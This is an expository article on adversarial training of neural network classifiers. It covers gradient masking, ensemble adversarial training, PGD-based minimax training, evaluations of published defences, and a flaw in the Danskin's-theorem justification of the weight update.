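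They call this an approximation ratio and describe the denominator as the optimal loss, but even a strong attack can miss the worst image, so the true ratios may be lower. The ratio also compares losses, not error rates. Even 19% is low, so a single step was never a good approximation to the worst case on this network. The important result is the drop in the ratio, because if training had removed the adversarial examples, the loss under the iterative attack would have shrunk as well. On MNIST, the ratio fell from 17% to 0% for one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% for another. It stayed highest, at 16%, for a fully connected network that had remained nearly linear, as expected if curvature causes the problem.

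The second piece of evidence is that images made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. With a budget of 16, one-step images made on an Inception v4 network raised the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 from 22.0% to 43.8%. One-step images made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 raised it only to 36.4%, even though that network had the same architecture as the one being attacked. This counts against the simpler theory that adversarial training had only made the network resistant to the perturbation directions it was trained on, because those directions were also less effective against an ordinary network that had never been trained on them.

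The adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 27% on one-step images made with its own gradients, but about 36% on those made with Inception v4's. An attacker with full access to a model can still use another network's gradients, so the extra knowledge can't make the best attack weaker. The 2014 MNIST results had shown the same reversal, but it was small enough to overlook. The Inception v4 result also undid the reassurance that Kurakin and colleagues had found in transfer rates, since one-step attacks made on another network did succeed.

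The most direct test was to move off the bump before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that begins with a random step of size α, smaller than ε, and spends the rest of the budget on the gradient step:

x₁ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x₁, y))

In the one-pixel example, a random step darkens the pixel by 0.05, to a point where darkening it further raises the loss. The gradient step then darkens it by the remaining 0.25 and reaches the loss of 3. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the total change stays within ε.

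The ImageNet experiment set α to half of ε and used the least-likely-class version of the gradient step. Adding the random step raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An ordinary Inception v3's error rate rose from about 70% to 80%, so its loss is also somewhat rough near the image, but much less so. The shorter gradient step does not explain these increases, because a plain one-step attack with a budget of ε − α was weaker than one with the full budget of ε.

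The attack failed because the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, not because it was too small. Adversarial training had increased the gradient's average length on ImageNet from 0.10 to 0.17, whereas some other defences make gradients so small that rounding ruins the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues next tried training on the randomised attack on MNIST, but the network became no more robust to either that attack or plain FGSM. The training did not find anything comparable to a simple defence that works on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, which is to round every pixel to black or white. On average only 6% of an image's pixels have values between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding undoes almost any change the attacker can make. When they put this rounding in front of an ordinary network, they measured an error rate of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack.

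### How researchers look for gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues advised anyone proposing a defence to test it with transfer attacks as well as white-box ones. The warning signs of gradient masking are a transfer attack that beats a white-box one, accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget, and a random start that makes an attack much stronger.

Gradient masking turned out to be common far beyond adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences from a leading machine learning conference of that year. They identified three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradients that an iterative attack needs, and developed a method to get around each. Masking can therefore make a multi-step attack fail too, though much less easily than a single-step one.

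*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons a defence appears to work and later fails. It defines gradient masking as a local gradient that doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples, which fits the 2016 network well. One of its checks plots the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the ball, with one axis running towards a known adversarial example, and for this defence the plot was full of spikes. Tramèr and colleagues had drawn similar plots for their MNIST network. Very close to the image, the loss rose steeply along the network's own gradient. Further out, it was almost flat in that direction, while the direction taken from another network led to a misclassified digit.

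Another check relies on an attack that doesn't need the model's gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points. This estimate is rough, so SPSA should do worse than PGD. It did for every model tested except one, which was masking its gradients. A better result from SPSA is good evidence of masking, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, because both attacks can miss the same adversarial examples.

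Masking can also arise in models that nobody has tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained networks to recognise marks on ballot papers and found that some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. These models looked robust until the attack used a different loss.

### Ensemble adversarial training

One solution is to take some of the adversarial examples from other networks, which the model being trained cannot influence. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues kept several ordinary networks with fixed weights and varied whether each batch's images were made with the current model's gradients or a fixed network's. A bump in the current model's loss around the clean image offers no protection against images made with a fixed network. The method can take less computation than standard single-step training, because the fixed networks' gradients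 need computing only once for the whole training set.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" trained one Inception v3 on adversarial examples from itself and two fixed networks, and another on examples from itself and three. It then attacked both models with examples from networks not used in training. The worst error rate over these transfer attacks was about 34%, compared with 40.8% for the standard adversarially trained network. However, training was slower, and the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with two fixed networks and 24.2% with three. The error rate under the white-box one-step attack also rose, from about 27% to 30% and about 43%, respectively. This is partly because the new models trained on fewer of their own adversarial examples, but the 27% had also made the standard model look more robust than it was.

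Results on MNIST were mixed. For one convolutional network, the worst transfer error fell from 29.3% to 14.5%. The fully connected network was less affected by masking to begin with. Its worst transfer error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed network, but fell to 29.8% with three.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the error under a future attack differs from the error in training by at most a measure of how much that attack differs from the ones used in training, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The guarantee therefore covers only similar attacks, and attackers soon found different ones. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes a multi-step attack that averages the current gradient with earlier ones, so that it depends less on the gradient at any single point. Images made with this attack on six networks at once, with a budget of 16, fooled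 the model trained with three fixed networks more than 40% of the time.

Na and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that multi-step attacks hardly transfer. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16, a network with standard single-step adversarial training kept 55.8% accuracy on multi-step adversarial images made using an ordinary network, but only 28.5% when the images were made using a second network with the same adversarial training. An attacker who knows how the defender trained the model can therefore train a copy in the same way and use it to make the attack, without needing the original weights.

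Ensemble training helped little against white-box multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates on ImageNet and MNIST similar to those of standard single-step training. Na and colleagues found that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under an iterative attack from 9.2% to 21.1%, but with a perturbation budget of 4, half the usual one. Mądry and colleagues dismissed the method as a white-box defence because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

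The images from the fixed networks stay hard throughout training because the current model's weights have no influence on them. For the same reason, they do not target that model's own weaknesses. A white-box attacker searches for those weaknesses and takes as many steps as the search requires.

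## What is the minimax problem, and how does PGD training approach it?

Single-step training failed because a network could make the attack's images easy to classify without becoming robust. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues responded by first defining the goal without mentioning any attack, and then looking for an attack good enough to train with. The goal is the minimax problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

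With the weights θ fixed, the inner maximisation searches for the allowed change δ that makes the loss on an image as large as possible. E is the average of these largest losses over all images and their labels. The outer minimisation searches for weights that make this average small. The allowed changes can form any specified set, here the ℓ∞ ball.

The maximum stands inside the minimum, so δ can depend on the weights. The formula therefore describes a white-box attacker.

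The 2014 training objective was defined using FGSM. In the earlier one-pixel example, it uses only the loss that FGSM reaches, 0.1, while the minimax objective uses the true maximum, 3, which gradient masking does not lower.

A small value also guarantees high robust accuracy. When the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is correct. If the largest loss in the ball is below 0.69, no image in the ball fools the network. If the largest losses average 0.07 over all images, at most about 10% of them can reach 0.69, so robust accuracy is at least about 90% against every attack within the budget, including future ones.

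The guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss, but an attack finds only a value at or below it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound.

The formula also joined attack and defence into one problem. FGSM approximates the inner maximisation in one step, and an iterative attack does so in several. Adversarial training uses one of these methods within the outer minimisation. A better attack is therefore also a better training method, if there is enough computing power to run it throughout training. The formula is still standard. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts it unchanged and names multi-step PGD as the typical way to approximate the inner maximisation.

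### Earlier versions of the formula

Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation later developed around the same idea. Measurements contain errors, and a solution that is optimal for the measured data can be very poor, or even break a constraint, if the true data differ slightly. Robust optimisation therefore defines an "uncertainty set" of values around the measured data and looks for the solution that performs best in the worst case within that set.

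Two groups applied this to neural networks in November 2015. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, put an uncertainty set around each training image and minimised the sum of the largest loss in each set. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, proposed almost the same objective. Both groups updated the weights on altered images alone, as Mądry and colleagues later did.

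Like Goodfellow and colleagues before them, the two groups solved the inner problem by treating the loss as linear and taking one step, which for the ℓ∞ ball is FGSM. Shaham and colleagues considered the exact maximum intractable in general and a full search at every weight update impractical. They mentioned projected gradient descent only as a way to solve the linearised problem for sets where the answer has no simple formula.

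The results looked good. Huang and colleagues limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ limit). With a limit of 1.5 on MNIST, their small convolutional network was 96.3% accurate under a one-step attack, compared with 90.7% when trained on the 2014 mixture of clean and altered images and 51.9% with ordinary training. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 altered digits that fooled an ordinary network. A network retrained on ℓ∞ changes classified 80.0% of them correctly, and its accuracy on clean digits rose from 99.09% to 99.33%.

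All these tests used attacks based on the same linear approximation as the training, and two results suggest that the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with batch normalisation tested by Huang and colleagues kept 74.7% accuracy under attack, only four points below the network they had trained to be robust. Shaham and colleagues reported the impossible 70% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.7.

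The minimax formula existed before 2017. That year, Mądry and colleagues added evidence that a multi-step attack solves the inner problem well enough in practice, a training method built on that attack, and tests with attacks stronger than FGSM.

### PGD training step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general method for optimising a function within a limited region. It takes a step along the gradient and, if the step leads outside the region, moves to the nearest point inside. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) For the ℓ∞ ball the formula is

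x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Projecting onto this ball is easy, because each pixel has its own limits. A pixel that has gone above x + ε returns to x + ε, one that has gone below x − ε returns to x − ε, and every value stays between 0 and 1.

PGD training repeats the following for each batch of images:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel.
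2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, move each pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project.
3. Repeat the second step until the attack has taken K steps.
4. Compute the loss on the final images with their true labels, and update the weights once to reduce it. The clean images play no part in this loss.

With a budget of 8, a CIFAR-10 pixel with a value of 100 can range from 92 to 108. Suppose PGD's random start puts it at 105 and the step size is 2. If the first two gradients are positive, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the third gradient is negative, the pixel moves back to 106. FGSM would have moved it from 100 to either 92 or 108 in a single step.

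For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven steps can move a pixel by at most 14, which is enough to reach either end of its allowed range from the middle but not to cross the full range of 16. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3.

Apart from the random start, this is the iterative attack that Kurakin and colleagues had tried in training a year earlier without success. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) partly credits the random start for the better result, since it makes the attack stronger. But nobody had isolated its effect, and the 2016 experiment also used larger photographs, a larger budget and a different network. One random start per image is enough in training, because each image gets a new one every epoch.

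Like FGSM training, PGD training treats the attacked image as fixed when it updates the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum, gives conditions under which this is valid.

Each attack step in PGD training needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The paper reports that training the seven-step CIFAR-10 network took 5,418 minutes, almost four days, on one graphics processor, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. This is 6.9 times as long, a little below the expected 8.

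The likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts an attack step as two forward passes' worth of computation and an ordinary training step as three. Seven attack steps and a weight update then come to 17 forward passes, or 5.7 times the computation of an ordinary step. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the slowdown as the number of attack steps.

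### A loss with two peaks

An image with one pixel is enough to show what the extra steps achieve. Let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L(δ) = 1 + sin(5δ)

At δ = 0, the loss is 1 and its slope is 5. FGSM follows the slope to the edge of the range, δ = 1, where the loss would be 6 if it were linear. The actual loss peaks before that point and falls to 0.04, so the attack makes the image easier to classify than it was originally.

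PGD with steps of 0.25 first moves to δ = 0.25, where the loss is 1.95. The slope is still positive, so the second step goes to 0.5, which is past the peak and has a loss of 1.60. The slope there is negative, so the third step returns to 0.25. The search then alternates between these two points, on either side of the peak at δ = 0.31, where the loss is 2. Smaller steps would keep the search closer to the peak. With steps of 0.05, it ends up alternating between points where the loss is at least 1.98.

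The slope at −0.5 is negative, so a search that starts there goes left. The loss climbs from 0.40 to 1.57 at −0.75 and to 1.96 at −1, close to a second peak at −0.94, which is just as high as the first. A search that starts at the clean image and follows the slope won't find this peak, because the slope at the clean image points the other way. From a start at −0.6, the first step leads to −0.85 and the second to −1.10, which is outside the range, so the projection moves the search back to −1.

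About 3% of random starts fail. They fall between δ = 0.94 and δ = 1, where the loss rises gently towards the edge, so the search gets stuck at δ = 1 with a loss of 0.04. The chance that two independent starts both fail is below 0.1%, which is why testers restart the attack several times and keep the result with the highest loss.

The example has one dimension, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the loss could in principle have a huge number of poor peaks and a few high ones that a search almost never finds. General theory does little to rule this out. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* that a related method, which updates the weights and the perturbations together, converges to the solution of the minimax problem. Their proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights (it curves upwards everywhere)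 and strictly concave in the perturbation (it has a single peak). As they acknowledge, deep networks satisfy neither assumption.

### 100,000 starting points

Mądry and colleagues therefore examined the peaks by experiment. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks.

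For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The peaks were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the ball, and their directions from the clean image were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two peaks, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, like the left-hand peak in the example.

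There seem to be many ways to fool a network on a given image, and they raise its loss by about the same amount. If so, it matters little which peak in the loss PGD finds. These losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones, and the average loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that the procedure was making progress on the minimax problem.

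Madry et al. conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does, though they concede that isolated, much higher peaks may exist. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

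On CIFAR-10 the conjecture held up well at first. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the published PGD-trained network again and found that its accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps, 45.3% under 100 steps, and 45.5% under 20 steps with ten restarts. More attack effort made a bigger difference on MNIST, where twenty restarts of a 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

For very small networks, researchers can compare the adversarial examples an attack finds with the closest ones that exist. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. By running it with different distances, they found the smallest change that would make a network with fewer than 100 hidden units classify an MNIST digit as a chosen wrong class. An iterative gradient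 attack came within about 12% of the smallest change on average, which supports the conjecture.

In many cases, however, the smallest change was 30% or 40% below the best one the attack had found. The attack had started in the wrong direction and ended at a worse solution, and taking random steps first did not help much. Restarts that all lead to similar peaks therefore do not prove that there is no higher peak elsewhere.

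The same experiment gave the first proof that PGD training does more than defeat existing attacks. In the 35 cases where the program finished for both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network, the smallest change needed to fool the network grew from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, an increase by a factor of 4.2. The result holds against every possible attack, but only for this tiny network and these cases.

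Tjeng and colleagues developed a faster exact method and applied it to all 10,000 MNIST test digits. For a small PGD-trained network at a budget of 0.1, PGD found an error rate of 9.03%, while the true rate was 9.74%. PGD missed more as the budget grew. For one convolutional architecture, trained separately at each budget with a certification method, PGD found an error rate of 4.1% at a budget of 0.1, where the true rate was 4.4%, and 39.2% at a budget of 0.4, where the true rate was 49.0%. The conjecture could still be true in these cases because it concerns only the adversarial examples that gradients can find, but the minimax formula's guarantee depends on all the adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

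### Why the network has to be large

Even a perfect solution of the minimax problem may be a poor classifier, because there may be no setting of the network's weights that gives a low worst-case loss. A robust classifier has to put the whole ball around each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which can require a much more complicated boundary than classifying the images alone. For example, a straight line that separates two groups of points may cut through many of the squares around them.

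To test this, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. They trained every version on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images, with a budget of 0.3. The smallest networks classified clean digits well after ordinary training, but after PGD training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD images fell. This may partly explain why multi-step training had seemed hopeless in 2016, although the ImageNet network in that experiment was not small.

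For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide:

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times as wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Ten times as wide, PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. The main benefit of the wider network was that it lost less clean accuracy under PGD training, 7.9 points compared with 13.3 for the narrower network. It also resisted transfer attacks better, with 64.2% accuracy on PGD images made with a separately trained copy, compared with 57.7% for the narrower network.

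### FGSM training and PGD training compared

The clearest argument for PGD training comes from three copies of the wide CIFAR-10 network, which differ only in how Mądry and colleagues trained them. The budget is again 8:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

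The second network classifies 95.1% of the FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images, where even the ordinary network gets 3.5% right. Testing only with FGSM would therefore make PGD training look like a large step backwards. The second network is also more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, the same warning sign that Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet.

In 2017, adding a random step before the gradient step had revealed the ImageNet network's weakness. Surprisingly, the third column shows that it makes almost no difference here, and the FGSM-trained network still gets 95.0% right. A defender who relied on that check would have missed the problem.

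The attacks on the PGD-trained network rank as expected if its gradients are informative. Twenty steps are more effective than one, and the random step makes FGSM slightly weaker because it uses part of the perturbation budget on noise when the gradient at the clean image already points in a useful direction.

The comparison uses a fairly large perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues note that with a smaller budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is therefore a reasonable attack to train with.

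Robust accuracy of 45.8% is still far from satisfactory, as the paper acknowledges. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network came much closer to the goal, with 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. The same network with ordinary training scored 6.4% under plain FGSM.

The *mnist challenge* (2017) invited others to submit stronger attacks on an MNIST network whose weights were secret, so only transfer attacks were possible. By the time the weights were released in October 2017, the best entry had reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%.

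In the MNIST network, which was simple enough to inspect, PGD training had left only three of the 32 first-layer filters active, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. This is close to Tramèr and colleagues' trick of rounding every pixel to black or white. But thresholds don't fully explain the network's robustness, because when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

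Thresholding also shows why MNIST is an easy case. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that the PGD-trained network does not perform much better than rounding the input. It found the network highly vulnerable to changes limited by straight-line distance, whereas Mądry and colleagues had measured considerable resistance. Thresholds may explain the disagreement, since a filter that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, which can mislead a gradient attack. The paper also found the network less robust than undefended ones when the number of altered pixels was limited.

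### The 2018 review of defences

Many other defences appeared at the same time as PGD training. In their 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, including PGD training, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

Here are three of them beside PGD training, all at a budget of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale:

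| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding of the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical ones (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 attack steps, as many as the attack needed to converge, and could not push the accuracy of PGD-trained models below the figure that Mądry and colleagues had published. They also noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for unusable gradients that the review recommends.

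The thermometer result is the most instructive because that defence included multi-step adversarial training. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its inventors designed a special attack, trained the network on seven steps of it and measured 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. The network had learned to withstand only a weak attack, and it was less robust than one with PGD training and no encoding. Its drop to 67% accuracy on images transferred from another network had already been a warning.

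The review failed to break two defences of this kind, PGD training and the cascade training of Na and colleagues, though Kannan and colleagues later described PGD training as the only one. Cascade training's accuracy, which the review could not lower, was only about 16% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training kept over 70%.

Athalye and colleagues qualified their verdict in two ways. Training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection when the attacker works under a different limit, as the MNIST network later showed, and nobody had yet made the method work on ImageNet.

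Kannan and colleagues tried this within months. They used 53 GPUs for about six days and trained on a mixture of clean and PGD images, because this worked better for them than PGD images alone. The attacks pushed each photograph towards a chosen wrong class, with budgets of up to 16. Training converged, which they took as the answer to the open question. But the network's accuracy under the strongest white-box attack was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the single-step network of 2016 and 0.7% for one with no adversarial training.

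## Does training on the attack's output reduce the worst-case loss?

When PGD training updates the weights, it treats the attacked image as fixed. But the worst image in the ball depends on the weights, so an update that lowers the loss on the current worst image could raise it on another. This can happen even if the attack finds a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that it can't, but the proof has a gap.

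### Danskin's theorem

For one image x with label y, the worst-case loss is a function of the weights alone:

φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

To minimise it, one has to know how fast φ changes when the weights move a little in some direction h. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the answer:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in D of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

Here D is the set of all changes δ that reach the largest loss. As the weights change, the largest loss rises at the fastest rate found among these worst inputs. The worst inputs also shift as the weights change, but near a maximum such a shift has no first-order effect on the largest loss. The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of allowed changes, such as the ℓ∞ ball, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists and is continuous.

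If there is only one worst input, δ*, the formula reduces to

∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

In this case, the gradient at the attacked image is the gradient of the worst-case loss. A small enough step against it lowers that loss, so the justification for PGD training is sound.

Mądry and colleagues extended this result to cases where several inputs tie for the highest loss. According to their corollary, a step against the gradient at any one of these inputs lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient isn't zero. In their proof, h is the gradient at the chosen input. Because that input belongs to D, φ′(θ; h) is at least h · h, which is positive. The worst-case loss therefore rises along h, and they concluded that it falls along −h.

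If the worst-case loss were a smooth function, training on the attack's output would reduce it. But the maximum of several functions can have a kink, where it can rise in both directions. Cevher gives a counterexample with a single weight w, a loss of wδ and δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so the attack can return δ = 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then 1, and the corollary implies that lowering w from zero reduces |w|, when it actually increases it.

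### When two inputs tie

Nothing is lost in that example, because w = 0 is already the best weight. The mistake matters more when an improvement exists and the update misses it. Suppose that a network has two weights and that inputs A and B tie for the largest loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 2) at A and (1, −1) at B. These are the rates at which the losses change in three directions:

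| Direction of the step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2), against A's gradient | −5 | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, 1), against B's gradient | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The update raises the worst-case loss whichever input the attack returns and however small the learning rate, even though the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that this can happen and that the 2017 corollary is therefore wrong. By then others had relied on the same reasoning. For instance, *Robust Large-Margin Learning in Hyperbolic Space* (2020) cites Danskin's theorem as ensuring a valid descent direction.

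Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but a near-tie causes the same problem when the step is a realistic size. Suppose the loss at A is 0.06 higher than at B. A is then the only worst input, so the theorem applies, and a tiny step against A's gradient reduces the worst-case loss. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss at A falls by 0.5 and the loss at B rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.04.

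Near-ties seem to be common, since the peaks that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD were far apart but almost equally high. Cevher reports the same pattern in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. This finding made PGD look like a reliable attack, but the corollary fails under these same conditions.

PGD training still works, partly because the attack runs again after every update. Suppose both losses in the example are linear in the weights and start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first update, against A's gradient, changes the losses to 0.5 at A and 1.1 at B, so the attack now returns B. After one update against B's gradient the losses are 0.6 at A and 0.9 at B, and after another they are both 0.7. Over the three updates, the worst-case loss goes from 1 to 1.1, then 0.9, then 0.7, and the weights move by (−0.3, 0), which is the direction that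 lowers both losses. In real training, each update also averages the gradient over many images, so a rise in the loss on one image may not raise the average loss.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that directly looks for the better direction. It runs PGD from several starting points and computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights for each resulting set of attacked images. It then combines these gradients using nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1, chosen to make the combined gradient as short as possible, and updates the weights in the opposite direction.

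In the example, the shortest mixture is one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's, which gives (1, 0). This is the average of the three PGD updates, found in a single update. A step against the shortest mixture lowers the loss at every input that went into it, unless the mixture is zero. For |w| at w = 0, the gradients 1 and −1 mix to zero, and no step lowers the loss. This method requires a separate attack and a separate weight gradient for every starting point.

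On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation gained robustness faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that their training was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), the combination most image classifiers used. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, told students in 2023 that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

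Most of DDi's apparent gain in robustness on text disappeared when the attack corrected for the model's overconfidence. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and attacked it by replacing words. The ordinary model kept 20.4% accuracy and the DDi model 61.1%. The DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which left the attack little information to guide its search. The attacker then rescaled the model's scores to make its confidence realistic, searched again and tested the altered reviews on the DDi model without rescaling. The model's accuracy fell to 23.1%.

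The illusion arose because DDi rescales every update to the same length. Raina and colleagues produced a similar illusion by adding this step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples. Some of DDi's benefit may be real. With five attack steps in training instead of three, it kept 31.1% after the correction, compared with 26.7% for five-step PGD training. However, the DDi figure varied by several points between runs. Raina and colleagues did not test image classifiers, so the CIFAR-10 results could still be genuine.

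### Weak attacks and networks with kinks

Besides ties, PGD training departs from the theorem in two ways, both of which Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. The first is that the theorem requires the point of maximum loss in the ball, while PGD finds only a local maximum. They argued that a local maximum is still the maximum within some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region and the update makes progress against that attacker.

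This argument is too weak to show that training reduces the worst-case loss. If the region can be arbitrarily small, it can contain only the FGSM image, so the argument would also justify FGSM training, which left a CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under PGD. The result depends on how close the attack comes to the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading when the attack falls well short, and notes that people generally stop the search early, after a small fixed number of steps.

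The other departure is that the loss of a network with ReLU or max-pooling units isn't smooth in the weights. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will never land on the problematic points because they make up a negligible share of all possible weights. That is reasonable for weights chosen at random, but minimisation can lead to such points. For example, |w| has a kink only at zero, which is also its minimum.

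The remaining evidence is experimental. The loss on PGD images falls steadily during training, but this is weak evidence because training uses the same attack, and the loss on FGSM images would also fall during FGSM training. It is more convincing that PGD-trained networks have held up against attacks not used in their training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply because the attack is inexact, but that training seems to give good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

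### When convergence has a proof

The theory is much stronger for convex problems. If the loss at each fixed input is convex in the weights, the worst-case loss is convex too. The gradient at any exact worst input is then a subgradient of the worst-case loss, by a version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at the current point and never rises above it. A step against a subgradient may raise the worst-case loss, as in the example with A and B, but a small enough step always brings the weights closer to the minimum. With suitably shrinking steps, the method converges.

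For logistic regression, training on the attack's output provably minimises the worst-case loss, because the loss is convex in the weights and FGSM finds the exact worst input. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that exact formulas for the worst input exist for some convex losses but generally not for non-convex ones. A deep network's loss is not convex in the weights, and its worst input has no exact formula.

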